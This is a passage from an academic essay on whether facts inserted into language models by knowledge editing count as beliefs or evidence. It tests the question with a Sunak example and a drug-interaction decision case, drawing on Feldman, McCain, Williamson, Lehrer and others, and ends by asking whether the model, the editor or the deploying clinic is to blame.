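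Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a model has an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false, and they propose four requirements for counting that representation as belief-like. The last column shows how each requirement applies to the Sunak edit.

| Requirement | What it means | A check after the Sunak edit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right where the model should know the answer | It marks familiar facts about British politics as true |
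| Coherence | It respects "not", "and" and "or", and rewording doesn't change it | It marks "Sunak is prime minister" and "Sunak is not prime minister" oppositely |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across subjects | The method works for marriages as well as offices |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing text | Reversing the mark on Sunak's premiership changes the answers that depend on it |

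A representation can meet these requirements to different degrees, and existing methods have had trouble finding one. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to tell true sentences from false ones with more than 80 per cent accuracy on common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added sentences containing "not". Other researchers have found that models may represent truth differently even for closely related kinds of statement. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track the truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense without a single representation of them.

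An edited fact that affects no other answers does badly on Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement, and probably on coherence. But their requirements apply to how a model represents truth in general, so a model could meet them for most of what it learned in training and still contain one badly edited fact. A failure to propagate is therefore much better evidence about whether the edit produced a belief than about whether the model has beliefs at all.

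### One-step and remote consequences

The laws of probability give one reason to treat the question about the prime minister's wife differently from questions about remote consequences. If a model has a credence of 0.95 that Sunak is prime minister and 0.95 that he is married to Murty, its credence that the prime minister is married to Murty must be at least 0.90, because its doubts about the two facts add up to at most 0.10. When a conclusion depends on ten such facts, the minimum falls to 0.50, and with twenty it falls to zero. A model is incoherent if it firmly holds both facts about Sunak and rejects the conclusion, but it might still be coherent if an edit to oven temperatures doesn't change its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.

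Remote consequences also take more effort to work out, and people often miss them, so failing to draw one is weak evidence against belief, even when the consequence is certain. Failing to draw a one-step consequence is stronger evidence if the model knows the other fact it needs and could usually answer similar questions before the edit. Tests of reversed facts also need that comparison with similar questions before the edit. Answering "Which office does Rishi Sunak hold?" requires no second fact, but models can also fail to reverse facts they learned in ordinary training.

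A single one-step failure could be an oversight. It becomes strong evidence against belief if the model also fails on most other one-step consequences, across different wordings, and can't correct itself when it has time to reason and can see the conflict. If a model named Sunak as prime minister but kept giving Johnson's wife, party history and former jobs under those conditions, it would have learned an answer to one question, and we would have little reason to credit it with a belief about who governs Britain. If it named Murty as the prime minister's wife as soon as it wrote down who the prime minister was, it would be closer to the man with the match, who had both beliefs he needed but didn't put them together.

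## Does it count as part of the model's evidence?

When an agent is uncertain, what it should do depends on its evidence. A doctor who prescribes a drug that harms a patient may have chosen well if nothing suggested the danger, but not if the patient's notes contained a warning. An edited model can state a warning when asked and still make choices as if it had never received it. Whether those choices are bad depends on whether the warning is part of the model's evidence, which is a different question from whether the model believes it. Someone can believe on a whim that a train will be late, but that belief doesn't give them a good reason to stay at home.

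### A choice between two drugs

Suppose someone edits a model to say that drug D interacts dangerously with drug E. When asked whether the two interact, the model says yes with probability 0.95. A clinic then uses it to choose a treatment for a patient who takes E. In comparing the options, the model treats the risk of an interaction as 0.02, just as it would have done before the edit. D is worth 10 if there is no interaction and −100 if there is, and a different drug that is safe with E is worth 6. If p is the probability of an interaction, the expected value of D is

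10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

| Probability of an interaction | Value of D | Value of the other drug | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −94.5 | 6 | The other drug |
| 0.02 | 7.8 | 6 | D |

D is the better choice only if the probability is below about 0.036. The model uses 0.02 and chooses D.

If the interaction is part of the model's evidence, D was a bad choice. If it isn't, and the rest of the evidence supports 0.02, then choosing D was reasonable and the answer of 0.95 is unsupported. In the first case the model needs to get better at using the evidence it has, and in the second it needs to receive the missing evidence in a usable form.

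Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapt several philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, and Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, argues that these models can acquire tacit knowledge. Neither work is about what evidence a model has when it makes a choice. Philosophers developed their theories of evidence for people, so the verdicts on the drug case below extend those theories to models and are not the philosophers' own.

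Whether the interaction counts as evidence could depend on how the model holds it, whether it is true and how the model acquired it. We can isolate the first factor by assuming for now that D and E do interact and that a competent pharmacist made the edit. The four main accounts of what evidence an agent has imply different answers.

| What the model has as evidence | Does it include the interaction when the model chooses? | Was choosing D reasonable? |
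|---|---|---|
| Everything it stores | Yes | No |
| Everything it can retrieve | Yes, if it could recall the interaction while choosing | No, if it could |
| Only what it has integrated | No | Yes, if its other evidence supports 0.02 |
| Whatever it can use for the question at hand | Yes for "Do D and E interact?", perhaps not for the choice | It depends on what the model could use in making the choice |

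### Everything the model stores

In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) describe evidentialism as the view that whether a belief is justified depends on the quality of the believer's evidence. *Evidentialism: Feldman on Having Evidence* (2014) points out that what the theory implies in every case depends partly on what it takes to have something as evidence.

Richard Feldman's "Having Evidence" (1988) starts from a person's total possible evidence, according to Perrine's *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession* (2018). This is all the information stored in the person's mind, including beliefs they aren't thinking about. On the simplest theory, the person has all of it as evidence. By that standard, the interaction is part of the model's evidence because it is in the weights.

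Feldman rejected this theory because it counts information a person can't use. Kevin McCain gives the example of Sara, a woman in her thirties who retains a memory that it was raining on a particular day when she was three. She could recall it only after years of training and therapy. If the memory were part of her evidence now, she would be justified in believing that it rained that day, but she seems to have no better reason to believe it than anyone else.

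The problem may be worse for language models. Researchers can sometimes extract information from a model's hidden states that the model neither reports nor acts on. If everything stored in a model counted as its evidence, the model could have evidence that only a researcher with special tools could find.

A defender of the storage theory could reply that evidence is a standard for judging choices, whether or not the agent can meet it. Dunn (2010), in *Bayesian Epistemology and Having Evidence*, similarly defends Bayesian theories, often criticized for requiring the impossible, by arguing that they are for evaluating agents' beliefs rather than for guiding agents. Sara's inability to recall the memory would then excuse her without changing what her evidence supports. This answers the objection that the theory is unfair to Sara, but the storage theory still implies that she would be justified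 in believing something that is, from her point of view, a guess.

### Everything the model can retrieve

Feldman's own theory is much narrower and counts only what a person is currently thinking of. While the edited model compares treatments, the interaction presumably plays no part in its processing, so it isn't evidence. If someone then asks about the interaction, it becomes evidence while the model is answering.

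Perrine objects that people know many things they aren't thinking about, such as where they live, even when they are asleep. If knowledge requires justification, and justification requires evidence, Feldman's theory implies that sleeping people know almost nothing. Perrine thinks it wouldn't help Feldman to say that they have "dispositional" knowledge. If dispositional knowledge isn't really knowledge, sleeping people still don't know where they live. If it is, people can have knowledge without the evidence that evidentialists say it requires.

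McCain proposes a broader theory in which evidence is always evidence about some question. A fact is available to a person as evidence about a question if they are aware of it or disposed to bring it to mind when thinking about that question. The edited model is disposed to recall the interaction when asked whether D and E interact, but apparently not when asked which drug to give. On McCain's theory, the interaction is therefore not part of the model's evidence about the treatment.

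In one of Perrine's counterexamples, which resembles the edited model, Ray is a leading researcher on child development whose studies conclusively show that children of a certain race develop some skills more slowly than others. He is also a racist, and when he thinks about why he believes this, only his racist reasons come to mind. He could still summarize the studies if asked. Perrine finds it very implausible that Ray's evidence excludes his memories of his own studies.

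Ray's case suggests that an agent's evidence depends on what it could bring to mind, not on what it is disposed to bring to mind. Perrine then considers a man named Hal, whose disabilities prevent him from following a train of thought. When asked, Hal consistently remembers that his sister lives in Nashville, and he seems to know it even when he is thinking about something else. To accommodate him, the theory can count as evidence whatever a person could recall if something directed their attention to the question. Language models also depend on people to raise most questions, so this version suits them well.

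However, asking the model whether D interacts with E makes the interaction much easier to retrieve, because the question names both drugs. A model that can answer may be unable to retrieve the interaction when it only has a patient's notes and a list of treatments. The retrieval theory needs to specify how much help the agent gets.

In the drug case, the model needs very little help, because the patient takes one drug and the model is considering one risky treatment, so there is only one pair to check. With five drugs and 20 possible treatments, there would be 100 pairs. A tester could let the model write out its reasoning about the treatment, without mentioning interactions in the prompt, and count how often it brought up this interaction. If it did so regularly, that would be a good reason, on the retrieval theory, to count the interaction as part of the model's evidence. The reason would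 be much weaker if the model could recall the interaction only when someone named both drugs.

### Only what the model has integrated

In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson gives evidence three roles: it rules out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it, good explanations explain it, and the probabilities of hypotheses are conditional on it. A model can recall a fact that never changes how likely the model considers anything else. Such a fact plays none of these roles for the model, which is a reason to count only integrated facts as evidence, although Williamson doesn't draw this conclusion.

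The philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which Budding applies to language models, suggests a way to define integration more precisely. Roughly, Davies requires a single underlying state to be the common cause of the different responses that depend on a piece of knowledge. The edited model would meet a similar requirement if the same state led it to affirm the interaction, avoid D for patients who take E and warn a patient on D against starting E, but not if the edit had changed only its answer to the direct question.

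Full integration is too strict a requirement for evidence. Neither people nor unedited models would have any evidence under it, because both miss some consequences of what they know. One definition that Fierro and colleagues consider is too strict in the same way, since it requires a model to believe everything its beliefs imply.

A more reasonable requirement is that the model uses the new fact about as well as it uses similar facts from ordinary training. Suppose it avoids drugs with familiar interactions in 90 out of 100 test cases, but avoids D for patients on E in only 5 out of 100. The model can clearly take interactions into account, but it isn't doing so with this one.

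The objection that an integration requirement makes it impossible to ignore evidence is harder to answer. If a fact counts as evidence only when it affects an agent's conclusions, then anyone who ignores a fact doesn't have it as evidence and can't be faulted for ignoring it. Williamson opens his paper with Holocaust deniers, who may be consistent and sincere but whose claims are improbable even on the evidence they have. In *Evidence as Knowledge Indicators*, Simion (2024) proposes that evidence consists of facts that bring a person closer to knowledge, partly to explain why it is wrong to resist evidence. A theory that lets people lose evidence by refusing to respond to it gets these cases wrong.

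The integration theory can avoid this result if it requires only that the model be able to use the fact, not that it always do so. If the model normally avoids D for patients on E but misses the problem in one very long set of notes, it has the evidence but overlooks it. If it chooses D for these patients every time, even right after writing down that the drugs interact, it is more accurate to say that it never had the interaction as evidence about treatment. This version of the theory differs from the retrieval theory only when an agent can recall a fact but can't use it.

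### Evidence for one question and not another

The interaction might count as evidence when the model answers questions about interactions but not when it chooses treatments. McCain's theory already makes evidence relative to a question, and Fierro and colleagues connect tests of ripple effects with knowledge relevant to a particular task. This approach fits the model's behaviour closely because it lets the answer vary for a fact that the model uses in some places and not in others.

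But it can explain away any failure if the model's own performance determines which facts are relevant to which tasks. Whenever a model failed to use a fact, its defender could say that the fact wasn't evidence for that task. The model could then never fail to respond to its evidence, and neither could a doctor who knew about the interaction but forgot it when writing prescriptions.

To avoid this, something other than the model's performance has to determine what it can rely on for a given task. One candidate is what is at stake. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, discusses the idea that someone can lose knowledge by taking an interest in a new question. Someone whose evidence strongly supports p stops knowing that p if they take up a question whose rational answer depends on whether they take p for granted. Weatherson thinks this is true but doesn't explain much, because a change of interests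 can also change a person's evidence.

We can apply this to an agent whose evidence makes the interaction 95 per cent probable. If the agent takes the interaction for granted, D is worth −100. If it allows for the 5 per cent chance that the drugs are safe together, D is worth −94.5. The other drug is better in both cases, so the agent can rely on the interaction when choosing between these treatments.

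Now suppose D could save the patient's life and is worth 10,000 if there is no interaction. Taking the interaction for granted still makes D worth −100, but allowing for doubt makes it worth 0.05 × 10,000 − 0.95 × 100 = 405. Which drug is better now depends on which calculation the agent uses, so it can't take the interaction for granted, although it can still use the probability of 0.95.

Stakes can therefore affect what an agent may rely on, but they do not excuse the edited model. The interaction is at least as relevant to the original choice as it was to the direct question, and if anything more relevant, because a patient's health depends on it.

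A better reason for treating the two questions differently is that they allow the model to do different things. If the model has to name a drug immediately, it may be unable to use an interaction that it could easily have recalled in writing. If it has time to reason and still doesn't use a fact that it can recall and apply, it fails to respond to its evidence. On this account, a fact is evidence for a task if the agent can retrieve and use it under the conditions of the task, whether or not it does. This seems the most defensible of the four answers, because it excludes Sara's memory, includes Ray's studies and allows for an agent neglecting its evidence.

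### All the evidence and what follows from it

An agent should base its conclusions on all of its evidence, not a selected part of it. Williamson shows why with a number chosen at random from 1 to 100. Suppose a completely reliable device reports that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50. There are 25 such odd numbers, so the probability that the number is odd is 25/26. A report that the number is either 50 or an odd number above 50 would, on its own, give the same probability. But both reports together imply that the number is 50, so the probability that it's odd is zero.

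This is known as the requirement of total evidence, and it means that the model's figure of 0.02 isn't justified just because it fits most of the model's evidence. Perhaps about 2 per cent of similar pairs of drugs interact. That was a good reason to use 0.02 before the model had specific information about D and E, but it no longer is if the edit is part of the model's evidence.

The requirement also means that the model shouldn't assign a probability of 0.95 just because the editor chose a strong edit. If the rest of the evidence supports 0.02, Bayes' theorem implies that reaching 0.95 would take new information that is 931 times as likely if the drugs interact as if they don't. A confirmed clinical finding might be that strong, but a rumour wouldn't be.

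The new information only has to raise the probability above 0.036 to reverse the choice, though. To do that, it has to be about 1.85 times as likely if the drugs interact as if they don't. Even a fairly doubtful warning should therefore lead the model to choose the other drug. Whether the model has the edit as evidence at all matters much more here than how much weight the edit deserves.

If the interaction is evidence, then together with the fact that the patient takes E, it entails that D is dangerous for this patient. A conclusion entailed by a body of evidence has probability 1 given that evidence, whether or not anyone has worked it out. So the evidence can support avoiding D before the model has concluded that D is dangerous for the patient. On Williamson's theory, that conclusion isn't yet part of the model's evidence, because the model doesn't know it.

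An agent with limited computation may not be able to check everything its evidence contains. Williamson describes an animal that searches its memory for a piece of information and gives up if it finds nothing within about five minutes. During the search, it can't tell whether the information is there. He warns that calling such creatures irrational risks calling people irrational too.

But the drug case calls for only one more step, and the model has a good reason to take it even if its evidence really does support 0.02. Suppose it could check a completely reliable source before choosing. There is a 0.98 chance that the source would clear D, which would then be worth 10. There is a 0.02 chance that it would report an interaction, and the model could switch to the other drug, worth 6. The expected value of checking first is

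0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 6 = 9.92

Choosing D without checking is worth 7.8, so the check is worth making if it subtracts less than 2.12 from the payoff. The model can therefore be careless in choosing D even if the interaction isn't part of its evidence. If its answers about drug interactions are usually right, it could check easily by prompting itself with the question of whether D and E interact.

Williamson makes a similar point about a biased employer who reads the CVs of candidates from a favoured group carefully and only skims the rest. He may know enough about one favoured candidate to make that person the best choice on his evidence, without believing anything false. He is at fault for how he gathered the evidence for an important decision. A secretary with no part in the decision could read the same CVs just as carelessly without being negligent. Likewise, a model answering a quiz about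 D has less reason to look for interactions than a model choosing a patient's treatment.

### Edits that are false

So far D and E do interact, but Hase and colleagues note that almost all evaluations change a model's answers from true to false, which is easier than correcting its mistakes. Performance on these tests is also a poor indication of how well an editor would fix real errors.

On Williamson's theory, no false edit can be evidence, because an agent's evidence is exactly what it knows (a thesis he calls E = K) and nobody can know something false. He argues that false evidence would be inconsistent with some true hypotheses, so an agent that used it to rule out hypotheses would rule out true ones. True evidence can still be misleading. For example, if someone frames an innocent woman, the facts about where the police found her fingerprints can make her guilt very probable.

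Suppose D and E are safe together and the edit is false. A model that used the edit consistently would choose the other drug and get 6, while a model that ignored it when choosing treatments would choose D and get 10. A propagation test would count the second model as a failure. But if E = K, that model was right not to base its choice on the supposed interaction, though it may have been right by accident.

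The edit may not even give the model the true evidence that D and E seem to interact. Thomas Kelly described a similar problem for people. In his example, a person hallucinates blood on a knife and believes it is there. The person might know only that there appears to be blood on the knife, but people who trust their eyes often don't form that more cautious belief. There is even less reason to assume that an edited model forms beliefs about how things seem to it.

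Williamson accepts that the person may have no evidence of blood but denies that they are being unreasonable, because they are using a good disposition, trusting their eyes, in bad circumstances. He distinguishes between what someone's evidence supports and whether their ways of forming beliefs usually lead to knowledge. This distinction also explains why tests with false edits are still useful. They can show whether a model is disposed to use what it learns, which would be a good disposition if the facts were true, but not whether it responds correctly to its evidence, because on Williamson's theory a false edit doesn't give it any.

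Other theories are more permissive. *Even if it might not be true, evidence cannot be false* also says that evidence cannot be false, but suggests that some philosophers could treat evidence as states of mind, which are neither true nor false. The model's state of holding that D and E interact could then be evidence even if D and E don't interact. The theory would still have to explain when a model has such a state and what the state supports.

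Zardini (2017), in *K ⊈ E*, also challenges the other half of E = K, arguing that a person can know something that isn't part of their evidence. If so, even a true edit that gives the model knowledge might not give it evidence.

### A fact that someone else implanted

Even if D and E do interact, the model may not know it, because someone implanted the fact without giving it any reason to believe it. Keith Lehrer's example of Mr Truetemp raises the same problem. Without Truetemp's knowledge, a surgeon implants a device in his head that measures the temperature accurately and causes him to believe the result. He has no idea why these beliefs occur to him and never checks them against a thermometer. Lehrer's argument is roughly:

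1. Truetemp's beliefs about the temperature are true, and a reliable process produces them.
2. He has no reason to think that they are reliable.
3. Someone with no reason to trust a belief of this kind doesn't have knowledge.
4. Therefore, a reliable process isn't enough for knowledge.

Lehrer allows for a simpler kind of knowledge that animals might have. According to *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7*, he thinks reflective knowledge requires a person to evaluate what they believe. By that standard, a model that repeats an implanted fact doesn't have reflective knowledge, even if the fact is true.

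Reliabilists reject the third step of the argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, the key idea in Alvin Goldman's version is that whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. Truetemp could therefore know the temperature without being able to explain how he knows it. Most people can't explain how their eyesight works either, but they still learn things by looking.

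Lehrer had also used the example against Alvin Plantinga's theory, and Plantinga gave a different reply. *Plantinga's Curious Reply to Lehrer's "Truetemp" Counterexample* (exapologist, 2010) quotes him as saying that Truetemp has a reason to distrust his beliefs about the temperature, because he thinks he is built like other people and none of them has this ability. An edited model may have no comparable reason to doubt an implanted fact, which could look to it like any other fact it learned unless someone warned it about the edit.

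If reliability matters, we have to decide which process to assess. An editor such as ROME would insert "D is safe with E" just as easily as "D interacts with E", so editing with ROME isn't reliable on its own. A hospital pharmacist who checks every interaction before inserting it might be very reliable, while a program that makes up false facts for a benchmark is not. The same edit could be an instance of both "editing with ROME" and "editing by a careful pharmacist". Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem, and Dunn has to address it in his reliabilist account of having evidence. For an edited model, it seems most natural to count the selection of the fact as part of the process, since the editing method doesn't include any check that the fact is true.

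Truetemp's device also differs from an edit because it keeps measuring, so his beliefs change with the temperature. An edit inserts one answer, which stays the same even if new research shows that D and E are safe together. A drug database that the model consults for every patient is much more like Truetemp's device.

Where someone learned a fact can matter even after they have forgotten the source. In a standard example, Sally learns from a *New York Times* science article that broccoli is good for health, and Sid learns the same thing from the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. Both later forget where they read it. Sally still seems justified in believing it and Sid doesn't, although neither can now produce any evidence. This is known as the problem of forgotten evidence, and it challenges the view that justification depends only on the evidence a person has at the time.

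Two models could differ as Sally and Sid do. A pharmacist edits one to say that D and E interact, and a program that picks pairs of drugs at random happens to make the same edit to the other. Their weights could be identical. If Sally and Sid differ in justification, only the first model is justified in what it says about the drugs. Egeland (2020), in *Against overconfidence*, disagrees with the usual view that memory preserves a belief's original justification, and argues that justification depends on what the person can access. By that standard, the two models are either both justified or both unjustified.

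Language models normally lose track of their sources. *How do LLMs give truthful answers* suggests that when a model answers immediately, it usually gives an answer because that answer appeared in sources such as Wikipedia, not because the model weighed the evidence. So if missing sources kept edited facts from counting as part of the model's evidence, they would also rule out most of what models learn in ordinary training.

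Ordinary training may still have an advantage over editing because it can be somewhat sensitive to how reliable a source is. Hase and colleagues cite work by Krasheninnikov and others in which models sometimes learned more from text that was useful for predicting later text. A direct change to the weights bypasses any such sensitivity, so whether the model ends up with a true fact depends entirely on the editor. Even if a true edit gives the model knowledge, it doesn't show that the model is good at acquiring knowledge, because a false edit would have worked just as well.

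### Whether the model or the editor is at fault

Someone can make a bad choice without being to blame for it. If a nurse files a note about a patient's allergy in a drawer that the doctor never opens, the clinic has the information but the doctor doesn't. The doctor may prescribe the wrong drug as a result, but most of the blame would belong to the nurse. If doctors at that clinic are supposed to check the drawer before prescribing, the doctor is at fault too.

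Suppose someone edits a model to state an interaction, tests only whether it repeats the fact, and then lets it choose treatments. That person is like the nurse. Under any theory of evidence, they had good reason to expect that the edit would not affect the model's choices, because such failures are well documented. A clinic that deploys the model without testing its choices shares the responsibility.

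There is more reason to criticize the model if it can recall the interaction, has time to reason and normally checks for interactions, but doesn't check this time. Williamson's norms apply to whole cognitive systems as well as to individual beliefs, so this criticism doesn't depend on whether the interaction was already part of the model's evidence. A system that chooses drugs without looking for dangers it could easily find is defective. The model may not be to blame, though, because it didn't choose its training, its edits or its job. If it is more like a database than an agent, it can be defective but not blameworthy, and the people who built and deployed it are responsible.
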